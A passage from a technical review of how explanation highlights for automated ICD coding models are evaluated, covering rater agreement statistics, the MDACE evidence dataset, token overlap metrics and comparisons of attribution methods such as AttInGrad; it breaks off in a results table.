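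Highlights rated only partially or hardly relevant often included stopwords (such as "the" and "of") or punctuation. This happened mainly with very frequent diagnoses such as hypertension and anaemia. Van Aken and colleagues explain that these conditions are so common in intensive care that the notes often don't mention them or the coders don't record them, which leaves the model without a clear pattern to learn. That is plausible, but the ratings cannot confirm it. A highlighted comma could also represent the clause before it, as Edin and colleagues suspected of PLM-ICD, and a doctor would call the comma irrelevant in either case.

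One highlight that the doctors found plausible was Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, for atrial fibrillation. The drug is a reasonable clue in an admission note, but a coder could not accept it as justification for code 427.31. The same highlight can therefore pass or fail depending on whether raters are asked to judge it as a clue to a diagnosis or as documentation of one. A study in which they judge clues will not expose the warfarin shortcut.

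### Agreement beyond chance

With two or more raters, researchers can check whether an approval reflects the highlight or the person rating it. The simplest measure is the share of highlights on which two raters agree, but this can be high for uninteresting reasons. Two doctors who each approve of nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither looks at the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

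κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Suppose two doctors rate 100 highlights in each of two invented studies.

| | Lenient pair | Divided pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 82 | 42 |
| Only the first accepts | 8 | 8 |
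| Only the second accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Both reject | 2 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

The doctors in each pair agree on 84% of the 100 highlights. In the lenient pair, each doctor accepts 90 highlights, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. In the divided pair, each doctor accepts 50, which lowers chance agreement to 0.5 and raises kappa to 0.68.

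Kim and colleagues did not calculate kappa, but their counts make it possible to do so for the label "highly informative". The coders and the lay annotators made the same decision about that label for 66% of the attention snippets and 77% of the distillation snippets. Kappa, however, was higher for attention (about 0.30) than for distillation (about 0.07). Raw agreement was higher for distillation mostly because both groups seldom used the label there.

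Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if one answer is much more common than the others. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about MIMIC-IV patients. On one set of questions, they agreed 75% of the time but kappa was only 0.34, because 72.5% of the answers were "False". On a harder set, they agreed 81% of the time and kappa was 0.74. A careful study therefore reports raw agreement, kappa and how often each rater gave each answer.

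In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked four specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, to compare two kinds of explanation. The models being explained predict outcomes such as death from intensive care measurements in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, not from notes. One kind of explanation listed the measurements that integrated gradients scored highest, and the other listed named clinical concepts that a sparse autoencoder had found inside the model. A language model turned each explanation into a short paragraph. For 50 patients, the specialists judged which paragraph showed better reasoning in clinical concepts and which was more useful for deciding what to do next, without knowing which method was which. They then saw the underlying analyses and judged which paragraph represented its own analysis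 more faithfully.

| Question | Majority for concepts | Majority for gradients | Tie | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Usefulness | 23 | 9 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Faithfulness to the analysis | 4 | 4 | 42 | −0.06 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the same correction to more than two raters. The specialists' agreement on individual patients was barely above chance, and on faithfulness it was slightly below chance. Yeo and colleagues attribute much of this to differences in how often the specialists called ties. On faithfulness, one specialist called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none. They add that when two specialists both chose a method on clinical concepts, they agreed 68% of the time. However, all four tended to prefer the same method, and their individual totals imply that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement.

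The 39 to 4 majority shows which style of explanation the panel preferred overall, but it is little help in judging the explanation for a particular patient. The preference may also be due more to wording than to content. A language model acting as judge chose the concept version by 33 to 15, but when Yeo and colleagues removed the names and descriptions of the concepts, its choices split almost evenly, 24 to 23.

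A rater's specialty can also matter. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients. Their Fleiss' kappa was −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement, so the study also reports Gwet's AC1, an alternative that lopsided answers distort less. One of the physicians, a gastroenterologist, judged 22 of the 41 scenarios comparable, and most of those 22 were outside gastroenterology.

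Clinicians can agree closely on some tasks. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), two senior clinicians independently scored 40 runs of AI agents on clinical tasks, using a seven-point scale with anchors fixed in advance and without knowing which model had produced each run. Their weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.82. The clear anchors presumably helped, but the material may have helped too, since it is easier to tell a competent run from a failed one than to choose between two fluent paragraphs about the same patient.

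### Why approval comes easily

Mullenbach et al., Kim et al. and van Aken et al. all told the raters which diagnosis the highlight was meant to support, so the raters were looking for a connection between the two. A doctor who sees 427.31 next to "takes warfarin" will think of atrial fibrillation, but if asked to name the code from the highlight alone, the same doctor might well answer V58.61, long-term use of anticoagulants. Hiding the code would make the test stricter, but it would also lower the scores of highlights that are good evidence for several related codes.

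Context words make snippets even easier to approve. Kim and colleagues print two sample snippets for tooth decay. In one, the four top-scoring words are "and right heart catheterization", and in the other they refer to an abdominal operation. Both snippets mention dental extractions, but only in the five words of context on one side. A coder could reasonably accept either snippet even though neither highlight is about teeth. Ten of the 14 words in each snippet are context, so the acceptance rates for CAML and RAC may overstate the quality of their highlights.

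People also look less for other passages when one is already marked on the screen. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, had 18 clinicians mark medical concepts in notes for about eight hours each, with software that sometimes filled in passages beforehand. The clinicians corrected wrong labels on these passages, but they were slightly more reluctant to change badly chosen passages and added fewer of their own. In exit surveys they said they had been thorough and reported no change in their behaviour. Rating a highlight is a different task, but it also begins with a passage someone else has chosen. Van Aken and colleagues asked their two doctors whether important words were missing. The doctors said yes for 32 of the 203 diagnoses, but the true number was higher if they behaved like the clinicians in Levy and colleagues'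 study.

Blinding raters to the method keeps them from favouring one they want to win, and it takes almost no effort. It is never complete, because raters can almost always tell that text matching produced a snippet that repeats the code's description. Blinding also doesn't remove the other pressures to approve snippets, though raters can resist these. Kim and colleagues' coders rejected nine in ten distillation snippets even though they could see the code.

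### What only a rating can capture

Experts can instead mark the evidence before they see any model's output, which avoids most of this generosity but defines the right answer too narrowly. A discharge summary may mention atrial fibrillation in the history, the hospital course and the final list of diagnoses. An expert who marks the first mention has not ruled out the other two, and a rater can accept any of them. Raters can also ignore exactly where a highlight begins and ends. In *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (2018), three experienced physicians marked the evidence for the same codes. One marked whole sentences and the other two marked keywords, which partly explains why their selections had an average overlap score of only 0.28, even though all three might well have approved of each other's choices.

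Clinicians can also rate highlights for predictions that have no correct evidence to mark in advance. Experts don't mark evidence for a diagnosis the patient doesn't have, so only a rating could have shown that doctors found most of ProtoPatient's false positives well supported. Ratings also work for predictions of readmission or death, for which no passage is the right answer.

The drawback is that a rating applies only to the snippet the clinician saw. Every new method produces new snippets that need new ratings, preferably from the same people under the same instructions. If experts mark the evidence once instead, researchers can score any number of methods against it.

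## Comparing highlights with evidence marked in advance

*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public set of clinical notes with the evidence for diagnosis codes marked. Without such a set, nobody had been able to score highlights for these codes automatically. The collection, MIMIC Documents Annotated with Code Evidence, covers 302 MIMIC-III admissions and gives the position of the words that justify each code.

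### Four coders and two ways of marking

The researchers, nearly all from 3M Health Information Systems, hired four professional medical coders in two teams of two. The coders read every note that billing rules allowed them to use, including physicians' notes and radiology reports but not nursing notes. They coded each admission from scratch in ICD-10, and could then recheck the notes for any of the hospital's own codes they had not assigned. Software converted their codes to ICD-9 so that the marked evidence could also be used with models trained on MIMIC-III.

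None of the four coders was treating the patients, and coders and doctors look for different things. In the invented note, the words "atrial fibrillation" are enough for a coder to assign code 427.31, but a doctor checking whether the patient had an irregular heartbeat would ask for the electrocardiogram. The instructions told the coders to "code as in real life" and move on once they felt comfortable with a code. The passages they marked average about two tokens and are often just the name of a condition. A highlight that matches MDACE therefore matches the text that supports a billing code, and a doctor's reasons for the diagnosis may be elsewhere in the note.

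The two teams had different instructions about how much evidence to mark. The inpatient team, which codes hospital stays, marked enough to justify each code. The "Profee" team, which codes the fees of individual professionals, worked on 52 of the same admissions and tried to mark all the evidence.

| | Inpatient team | Profee team |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Enough evidence | All evidence |
| Admissions | 302 | 52 |
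| Marked passages | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Passages per code | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Passages found in discharge summaries | 87.3% | 28.5% |
| Agreement before discussion (α) | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after discussion (α) | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and allows one passage to support several codes. They come from three charts that both members of a team coded independently. The two coders then discussed their differences, and a supervisor settled whatever remained. The figures of 0.53 and 0.24 measure how far the coders agreed when working alone. Motzfeldt and colleagues cite the figures of 0.97 and 0.96 as a reason to trust the dataset, but those measure agreement after the coders had discussed their differences.

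Some of the early disagreement was harmless. For one code, a coder marked "asystole" in the discharge summary and her colleague marked "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note, and both terms are correct. Even so, a model that highlighted "cardiac arrest" when the final markings contained only "asystole" would get no credit. The coders also differed over optional codes for symptoms and external causes, and one member of the Profee team was inexperienced.

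### Codes that the hospital assigned and the coders did not

The coders often disagreed with the hospital as well. The hospital's records contained 5,250 codes for the 302 admissions. The inpatient team confirmed 2,370 of them, or 45.1%, and added 1,044 others. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* reports an average overlap of 37% per document. This figure is probably lower mainly because its total includes every code that either side assigned. Dividing the 2,370 shared codes by all 6,294 of those codes gives 37.7%.

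Low overlap can occur without carelessness on either side. More than 37% of the admissions had no operative note, so the coders marking evidence could not find any for operations that the hospital had billed. A third of the hospital's codes that the inpatient team did not confirm were procedure codes. Cheng and colleagues suspect that changes to coding guidelines since the original billing explain some of the remaining gap, but they had no record of how the hospital's coders had worked.

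Models learn from the hospital's codes, so the mismatch with MDACE's codes puts them at a disadvantage. On the same admissions, about 78% of PLM-ICD's eight most confident codes were correct by the hospital's list and 55% by the MDACE list. A highlight can therefore be a good explanation of a code the hospital assigned even though MDACE has no marked evidence to compare it with.

Missing evidence is common in the newer database too. In *From Documents to Spans* (2026), an automatic search of MIMIC-IV discharge summaries found no supporting passage for 20.6% of code assignments, though it may have missed some passages. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* attributes such gaps in its own sample of MIMIC-IV notes mostly to hospital coding errors. But the most frequent code on its list of unsupported codes is Z87.891, a history of nicotine dependence. Doctors usually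 record smoking under social history, which the curators of MIMIC-IV removed to protect privacy. In those cases, the hospital's coder may well have read a sentence that is missing from the public version.

### Scoring one highlight

Suppose a coder marks "atrial fibrillation" in the invented note as the evidence for 427.31. The tokenizer splits "fibrillation" into three pieces, so the evidence is four tokens long. A model's highlight covers six tokens: "atrial", the first and last pieces of "fibrillation", "warfarin", the full stop after it, and "fall" from the first line. Three of the six are evidence.

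| Measure | What it divides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Shared tokens by highlighted tokens | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Recall | Shared tokens by evidence tokens | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | Twice the shared tokens by highlighted plus evidence tokens | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Intersection over union | Shared tokens by all tokens in either set | 3/7 = 0.43 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which simplifies to the formula in the table. It can also be calculated from intersection over union (IOU), as 2·IOU/(1 + IOU). The two measures therefore always rank individual highlights in the same order, so reporting both does not provide a second, independent test.

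Exact span match is stricter because it counts an unbroken run of highlighted tokens as correct only if it has the same start and end as a marked run. The example scores zero because the gap in the middle of "fibrillation" breaks the diagnosis into two runs. If the model also highlighted the missing piece, one of its three runs would match, and span recall would rise from 0 to 1, while token F1 would rise only from 0.60 to 0.73. A display program that colours whole words would hide this gap from the reader.

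Edin and colleagues add two more lenient measures. The first counts a marked passage as found if the highlight includes any of its tokens, and the second measures how much of each found passage the highlight covers. In the example, the highlight finds the only marked passage and covers three quarters of it. They also report the empty rate, the share of codes for which no token reaches the cut-off. A method could otherwise improve its precision by highlighting words only in easy cases and leaving the coder with nothing in hard ones.

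Cheng and colleagues show a real case with the same code. The coder had marked "Atrial fibrillation" once. A model's attention highlighted "Atrial" in two places and "atrial" in a third, but never "fibrillation". If we count each word as one token and assume that one of the three was inside the marked phrase, precision is 0.33, recall 0.50 and F1 0.40. After training on marked evidence, the model highlighted the full phrase in two places. If we again assume that one of these was the marked phrase, F1 rises to 0.67. It is below 1 only because the model also highlighted a mention that the coder hadn't marked.

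Position-independent matching removes this penalty by comparing the words and ignoring where they occur. It raised token F1 from 0.43 to 0.57 for the best method that Cheng and colleagues tested. However, it can also match a word used in two different senses. In their example, "hr" may mean heart rate in the marked passage and hour in the highlighted one. Ignoring location does not help with synonyms either. For long-term use of antiplatelet drugs, one MDACE coder marked only "plavix 75 mg" in the list of admission medicines. The discharge list contains clopidogrel, the generic name for the same drug, and a highlight there would score zero with either kind of matching.

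Errors in the markings also lower scores. Cheng and colleagues found that coders had sometimes marked only part of a phrase, such as "effusions" when the proper evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions". They corrected what they could and expect that some errors remain. In *Less is More*, Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025) expand each highlighted token to the whole clinical phrase around it, so that "Heart" becomes "Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction". Most readers would prefer the whole phrase, but where a coder had marked only "effusions", expanding the highlight to "bilateral pleural effusions" would cut its precision from 1 to 0.33.

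### A ceiling on F1

Many studies highlight a fixed number of tokens, K, for every code. If the evidence contains E tokens and K is at least E, the highlight and the evidence can share at most E tokens. The formula for F1 then gives

F1 ≤ 2E / (E + K)

A perfect method reaches this limit and cannot pass it. With four evidence tokens, as in the invented note, the ceiling falls quickly.

| Highlighted tokens | Highest possible F1 |
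|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.04 |

The six-token highlight scored 0.60 out of a possible 0.80. A 50-token highlight would score only 0.15, even if it included all of the evidence. The largest K in the table is realistic, since *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* highlights 200 tokens per code in one comparison, though against longer evidence. Scores from studies with different values of K are therefore not comparable, and a low F1 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest score possible.

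Using a cut-off on the scores instead of a fixed K lets the number of highlighted tokens vary with the code, but it doesn't remove the problem of unmarked mentions. If the summary names atrial fibrillation three times and the coder marked one mention, highlighting all three covers 12 tokens, of which only four are marked, so the F1 is at most 0.50. This must happen often, because the inpatient markings average 1.2 passages per code, compared with the Profee team's 3.4.

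### Beckh and colleagues look closer

Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, examined both the teams' markings and the highlights that two good models produced. The inpatient and Profee teams had 118 notes in common and assigned the same code in 331 cases. The smaller set of evidence lay strictly inside the larger one in only 55 of those cases (17%). The researchers had expected the inpatient team's evidence to be a subset of the Profee team's, because the inpatient team marked enough evidence to support a code and the Profee team marked all of it.

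This is a poor result for markings that are supposed to be complete, although the test may be harsher than it sounds. In mathematics, a strict subset must be smaller than the set that contains it. If Beckh and colleagues used the term in that sense, cases in which both teams marked exactly the same words would count as failures. Even so, the Profee markings are unlikely to include every passage that a competent coder would accept. Cheng and colleagues say the team probably marked most of the evidence, given how many notes some admissions had.

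The inpatient team's marks were no nearer the start of the documents than the Profee team's. Beckh and colleagues had also expected the inpatient team to mark the first suitable mention, because people usually read from top to bottom, but its evidence clustered at both the beginning and the end. Crediting highlights on the first mention would therefore not be enough alone to correct the scores.

The wording of evidence varies much more for some codes than for others. Coders marked evidence for I10, ordinary high blood pressure, 133 times in eight wordings, such as "HTN" and "hypertensive". For Z87.891, a history of nicotine dependence, they marked 20 passages in 19 wordings. One was "in the distant past", which is evidence only when read with the words about smoking earlier in the sentence. A highlight on those earlier words would not overlap with the marked passage.

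Beckh and colleagues used AttInGrad, which multiplies attention by a gradient score, to produce highlights from two versions of PLM-ICD from Edin and colleagues' work. The supervised model was trained on marked evidence as well as codes, and the other on codes alone. For each version, they chose the training run with the best explanations. The test used the 61 inpatient discharge summaries that were not used in training, with 586 cases.

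Beckh and colleagues argue that F1 does not measure how close a highlight is to the marked evidence, which matters because a highlight often only needs to draw a coder's eye to the right part of the page. They therefore sorted the highlights into five groups. *Explainable ICD Coding via Entity Linking* (Barreiros, Coutinho and colleagues, 2025) describes the coder's job similarly, as making sure that at least one explicit passage justifies each code.

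| Group | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | The highlight and the evidence are identical |
| Proximate | The highlight touches every marked passage, and any extra tokens are within ten tokens of the evidence |
| Partial | There is some overlap, but the highlight misses a passage or has tokens farther away |
| None | No token in common |
| Empty | Nothing reached the cut-off |

The six-token highlight in the invented note would be partial, because "fall" is at least eleven tokens before "atrial". Without "fall", it would be proximate. A coder would find the diagnosis just as quickly either way, so the boundary between the two groups is somewhat arbitrary. Beckh and colleagues accept that the right distance depends on what the highlight is for.

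The supervised model highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. Far fewer highlights were exact, and these were usually plain disease names such as "anemia" and "osteoarthritis". The two models' highlights fell into the same group in 74% of cases. Both models had little trouble with abbreviations but sometimes had trouble with capital letters. The tokenizer broke "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" into nine pieces, and neither model highlighted the relevant ones.

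A highlight needs only one correct token to count as a match, which is easy to achieve. One that covered the entire summary would always count, as would one that combined "atrial" with a dozen irrelevant words. The 80% figure therefore shows that the models usually led to a marked passage, but not how much else a coder would have to read. Beckh and colleagues observed that the models tended to extract more than the coders had marked, often repeated mentions of the same condition. In one summary the highlight covered "hypertension" in four places.

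The highlights that did not match were better than their score suggests. Two team members with basic medical knowledge compared the words in every non-match with the words the coder had marked. They judged 46% of the supervised model's non-matches and 53% of the other model's to be equivalent in meaning. They required an equivalent for each marked word, such as "obese" for "obesity". Counting these cases as matches would bring the supervised model's score close to 90%.

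That figure is probably a little generous, because the two judges compared the words without the surrounding text, and the same words can mean something different elsewhere. For example, "hypertension" in a list of the mother's illnesses is not evidence for the patient's code, and neither is "no history of hypertension". Beckh and colleagues say that a more precise analysis would need experts. Still, about half of the apparent failures came from matching by location, so reading a no-match rate as an error rate makes the highlights seem much worse than they are.

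### Drugs and related illnesses

Some highlighted words were neither marked by a coder nor repeats of marked words. A model highlighted "ACE", from the name of a class of blood pressure drugs, next to "hypertension", and the antiviral acyclovir next to "shingles". For code 311, depressive disorder, "anxiety" appeared alongside "depression". Cheng and colleagues report a similar case in which attention highlighted "creatinine", a blood test of kidney function, as evidence for acute kidney failure.

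Beckh and colleagues ask whether such a model is mistaken or correct. They argue that a drug the patient took before admission points to a disease but should not be the main explanation, because many drugs have several uses. They hold that a drug the doctor prescribed after making the diagnosis does not explain that diagnosis.

That rule is sound for justifying codes but too strict as an account of the model, which reads the whole summary at once and can learn that acyclovir goes with shingles regardless of the order of events. The highlight may then accurately show a shortcut the model uses, even though an overlap score counts it as an error. Acyclovir also treats herpes, so seeing it highlighted warns a coder that the model might assign shingles to a patient with cold sores.

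Whether a drug is good evidence also depends on the code and on who does the marking. "Warfarin" supports V58.61 (long-term anticoagulant use) but not 427.31 (atrial fibrillation). For the dataset in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, people with medical degrees could mark drugs as support for a diagnosis. They marked digoxin for atrial fibrillation, although it also treats heart failure. They marked aspirin and Plavix for long-term anticoagulant use, although ICD-10 has a separate code for antiplatelet drugs such as Plavix. A model that highlights drug names will therefore do better against their markings than against MDACE.

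### Wrong codes have no evidence to match

A coder sees a highlight for every code the model suggests, including the wrong ones. Overlap scores leave out wrong suggestions because they have no marked evidence, and Beckh and colleagues' test included no highlights for them. The test did include highlights for codes the model had missed. The supervised model had correctly predicted 374 of the 586 cases and missed the other 212, so more than a third of the highlights in the test were for codes that the system would not have shown a coder.

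Including missed codes is reasonable for comparing explanation methods, since every method then explains the same list, but it is less useful for judging a product. Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many wrong predictions they left out.

A system can produce many highlights that nobody can score against evidence marked in advance. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KREL*, built a coding system in which a language model picks out passages from the note and later checks candidate codes against them. In a test on MDACE, it found 53% of the 541 correct codes, or about 287. But only 48% of the codes it assigned were correct, which implies about 310 wrong codes whose passages had no marked evidence to be scored against. These passages matter most to a reviewer, because a persuasive one could lead her to accept a wrong code. Van Aken and colleagues' doctors found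 most highlights for false alarms relevant, so highlights for wrong predictions can be persuasive.

Some codes that count as wrong may also be defensible. The MDACE coders left more than half of the hospital's codes unconfirmed, sometimes because a note was missing. A model trained on the hospital's billing will tend to predict those codes.

### Reading a high or a low score

A low score has several possible causes, which call for different responses. A highlight on "clopidogrel" where the coder marked "plavix" scores zero, and so does a highlight on "fall" for atrial fibrillation. The first would serve a coder well, while the second suggests a bad explanation or a bad model. Someone has to read the highlights to tell these cases apart. People don't match each other perfectly either. Two annotators with medical training had an average token F1 of 0.53 on the codes they both marked in 13 MIMIC-IV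 notes. Their markings were longer than MDACE's, so the figure does not carry over directly, but it makes 1.00 an unrealistic target.

A high score means the highlights can help a coder find the documentation quickly. It doesn't show that the model used the highlighted words. The diagnosis model and the warfarin model described at the beginning would both score 1.00 if each highlighted only "atrial fibrillation". For a code like I10, with eight wordings across 133 passages, a simple word search could also score well.

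Overlap scores are most useful for comparing methods that explain the same codes from the same model on the same notes, with the same number of highlighted tokens. The gaps in the markings then affect every method, but not equally. A method that highlights all mentions of a disease is penalised more than one that highlights only one mention, if that mention happens to be the marked one. The Profee markings would reduce this bias, but they cover only 52 admissions, and Edin et al. and Beckh et al. both scored their highlights against the inpatient team's markings.

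## Which explanations come closest to the marked evidence

Coders would have to mark evidence again for every code system and every new version of one, which is expensive. Edin and colleagues therefore tested whether a model trained only on codes could produce highlights as good as those from a model also trained on marked evidence. They trained the modified PLM-ICD in five ways and scored the highlights that several attribution methods produced from each version. They used MIMIC-III discharge summaries for training, including 181 from MDACE, then chose the cut-offs on another 60 MDACE summaries and tested on the remaining 61. Because training has a random element, they trained each version ten times.

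### Five ways to train one model

The baseline was trained only on codes, while the supervised version was also trained on the coders' marks. It used a technique from Cheng and colleagues that adds a penalty, which grows as the attention weights for a code move away from the marked tokens. In the invented note, the attention for 427.31 should then fall mostly on the four tokens of "atrial fibrillation", with little on "warfarin" or the full stop.

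The other three versions used techniques that had produced more plausible explanations in image classification, where they discourage a model from relying on irrelevant details. Input-gradient regularization changes the quantity that training minimises from the ordinary error L to

L + λ‖∂L/∂X‖

where X stands for the numbers that represent all the tokens and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient is large if tiny changes to those numbers would change the error a lot. Edin and colleagues expected a model with small gradients to rely on fewer words.

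Token masking pursues the same aim more directly. It starts with two copies of the trained baseline, a teacher that stays fixed and a student that continues to learn. For each batch of notes, the software looks for a mask M that hides as much of the input as possible without changing the student's output much. It does this by minimising

‖M‖ + β‖f(X) − f(X_M)‖

where ‖M‖ is the amount of input left visible, X_M is the note with the rest hidden, f is the student's output, and β sets how much a change in that output counts. The masks hid about 90% of the input. The student then learns to give the same output for the masked note as for the full one, while staying close to the teacher on the full note.

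This procedure does not identify which words are medically relevant. If the baseline assigned 427.31 because of "warfarin" and "fall", the mask would keep those two words and hide the diagnosis, and the student would be trained to use the same shortcut.

The last technique, projected gradient descent, searches for the small change to the numbers representing the tokens that most increases the model's error. It then trains the model to assign the right codes despite that change.

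All five versions assigned codes about equally well, with F1 between 67.5 and 68.1 on the test notes. (F1 scores in this section are percentages.) Their highlights differed more. The table gives the average token F1 over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs.

| Training | Attention | Input × gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 41.5 ± 3.2 |
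| Codes and marked evidence | 42.2 ± 3.7 | 32.0 ± 1.4 | 43.0 ± 1.9 |
| Input-gradient regularization | 37.7 ± 5.9 | 33.0 ± 0.7 | 41.2 ± 4.0 |
| Token masking | 37.0 ± 5.5 | 33.1 ± 1.4 | 41.9 ± 3.4 |
| Projected gradient descent | 35.4 ± 8.3 | 31.4 ± 1.4 | 39.3 ± 7.1 |

### AttInGrad accounts for nearly all of the gain

Edin and colleagues recommend AttInGrad with token masking. It scores 41.9, nearly the same as attention trained on marked evidence (42.2) and 5.3 points above plain attention. With ten runs each, the standard error of the 5.3-point difference is about two points, so luck in training is unlikely to explain it.

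Token masking contributes very little to this result. AttInGrad already scores 41.5 on the ordinary baseline, and a difference of 0.4 is far smaller than the variation between runs. The training techniques have a clearer effect on input-times-gradient, which varies less, but they raise its score by only about 1.5 points. The researchers could not establish why the score rose. They had hoped to show that the new versions relied on fewer words, but their analysis of how widely the scores were spread across the note was inconclusive.

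For a coder, the biggest improvement may be that fewer codes are left with no highlighted words, which F1 hardly reflects. With plain attention, no token reached the cut-off for 21.1% of codes. This fell to 13.5% for attention trained on marked evidence and 2.8% for AttInGrad with token masking.

Training on marked evidence improved attention by 5.6 points and input-times-gradient by only 0.4. If the supervised model had learned to base its codes on better evidence, one would expect the gradient scores to improve more. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly corrected where the attention weights point and barely changed the model's reasons for assigning codes. That is a reasonable reading, and it implies that explanations can match the coders' marks more closely without the model using better evidence.

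The methods that alter the text were slow, so the researchers tested them on a single training run. On that run AttInGrad scored 39.9, attention 38.3, LIME 36.1, integrated gradients 34.4, occlusion 32.9 and KernelSHAP 21.5. LIME did better here than its results on kidney-stone summaries would suggest, and it highlighted something for almost every code. AttInGrad's lead of about four points over LIME is weak evidence that AttInGrad is better, because it comes from one run and 61 notes.

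KernelSHAP's low score is partly due to the cut-off. Its five highest-scoring tokens contained 35.0% of the marked evidence, about as much as those of input-times-gradient (36.4%). But for 29.9% of codes, no token reached the cut-off. KernelSHAP seems to rank the words within a note reasonably well but to produce scores that don't suit a single cut-off.

### The cut-off still needed marked evidence

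AttInGrad with token masking needs no marked evidence for training, but the researchers used the 60 marked summaries to choose its cut-off, as they did for every other method. A hospital with a new code system would have to mark evidence in a few dozen notes or choose a cut-off by eye.

The comparison between methods does not depend on this tuning. If each method highlights its five highest-scoring tokens, plain attention finds 40.3% of the marked tokens, attention trained on marked evidence 45.3%, and AttInGrad with token masking 45.5%. The last two are again nearly level, about five percentage points ahead of plain attention.

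The scores include codes that the models failed to assign. Counting only the codes that the baseline assigned correctly raises AttInGrad's F1 from 41.5 to 43.9 and attention's from 36.6 to 39.6. AttInGrad left only 0.2% of these codes without a highlight.

### Runs of the same model differ, and punctuation is a large part of the reason

A hospital would use one trained model, so the spread between training runs matters as much as the average. Plain attention scores 31.3 in a run one standard deviation below its average, slightly worse than input-times-gradient, and 41.9 in a run one standard deviation above, the same as the recommended combination. Two hospitals could therefore train the same software on the same notes and get equally accurate codes but highlights of very different quality.

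Even an average over ten runs can be misleading. Edin and colleagues repeated the comparison of the versions that need no marked evidence, using 242 test notes. Most results were similar, but input-gradient regularization gave much better attention highlights than before. The researchers attribute this to luck, because none of its ten new runs was unusually bad. Beckh and colleagues' figure of roughly 80% of highlights touching marked evidence comes from a hand-picked good run, and a typical run would probably do worse.

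F1 was lower in runs where the five tokens ranked highest by attention more often included punctuation or other tokens without a letter or digit. The researchers suspect that the network stores information about a phrase in nearby punctuation. If so, one run may store it in the full stop after "warfarin" and another in the word itself.

Setting the scores of these tokens to zero tests how much they matter. The researchers did this for the baseline.

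| Method | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.5 | 40.2 |
| Input × gradient | 31.6 | 31.7 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 42.4 |

Filtering out punctuation, which takes a few lines of code, raised attention's score by 3.7 points, about two thirds of its gain from training on 181 notes with marked evidence. With the filter, AttInGrad scored 42.4 on the ordinary baseline, so neither token masking nor supervision was necessary to reach 42. The filter might also have improved the supervised model, but Edin and colleagues did not report that test. AttInGrad stayed about two points ahead of filtered attention, so its advantage does not come only from suppressing punctuation.

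All these results come from one hospital's notes and one type of model. An F1 near 42 leaves a lot of room for improvement, even allowing for the repeated mentions that MDACE's coders did not mark.

### A newer dataset with longer evidence

Mingyang Li and colleagues built a second test set, RD-IV-10, for *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. It contains 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries with ICD-10 codes. The annotators saw the hospital's codes and marked every word, phrase or sentence that they thought supported each one, whereas MDACE's coders had coded each admission from scratch. The RD-IV-10 annotators found support for about 93% of the codes, so researchers can score highlights for most of the labels that a model learns to predict.

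RD-IV-10's annotators also marked more text per code, with about 2.4 passages averaging 5.4 tokens, compared with 1.2 passages of about two tokens from MDACE's inpatient team. For a code for long-term antiplatelet use, one RD-IV-10 annotator marked several mentions of aspirin, Plavix and clopidogrel, as well as a sentence saying that the patient had declined cardiac catheterization. That sentence gives some background to the treatment, but a professional coder would not need it and might well reject it.

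One annotator with a bachelor's degree in medicine marked all 150 notes. A second, with a master's degree, marked some of the codes in 13 notes as a check. About 80% of the first annotator's tokens also appeared in the second's markings, but only 44% of the second's appeared in the first's, because the second marked far more text. Scores on RD-IV-10 depend on the first annotator's sparser markings, so a highlight that counts as too long might have satisfied the second annotator.

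### Language models that quote the note

Li and colleagues compared attention highlights with passages selected by general-purpose language models. They gave a model the note, one code and its description, and prompted it for the exact words, phrases or sentences related to the code. The annotators received a similar instruction, and both tasks involved finding support for a code that someone else had already assigned.

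PLM-ICD was trained to predict codes without any examples of good evidence, and its attention weights are a by-product of that training. The comparison with Gemini shows which system is better at finding supporting text. Gemini's quotations do not explain PLM-ICD's output, and the comparison does not test whether they would reflect Gemini's own reasons for choosing a code.

The table gives results for 64 notes, with tokens matched regardless of position. The second column is the number of highlighted tokens divided by the number of marked ones. The last column is the F1 that a highlight of that length would reach if it contained all the marked evidence.

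| Source of highlight | Length relative to evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 2.3 | 26.7 | 61.9 | 37.3 | 60 |
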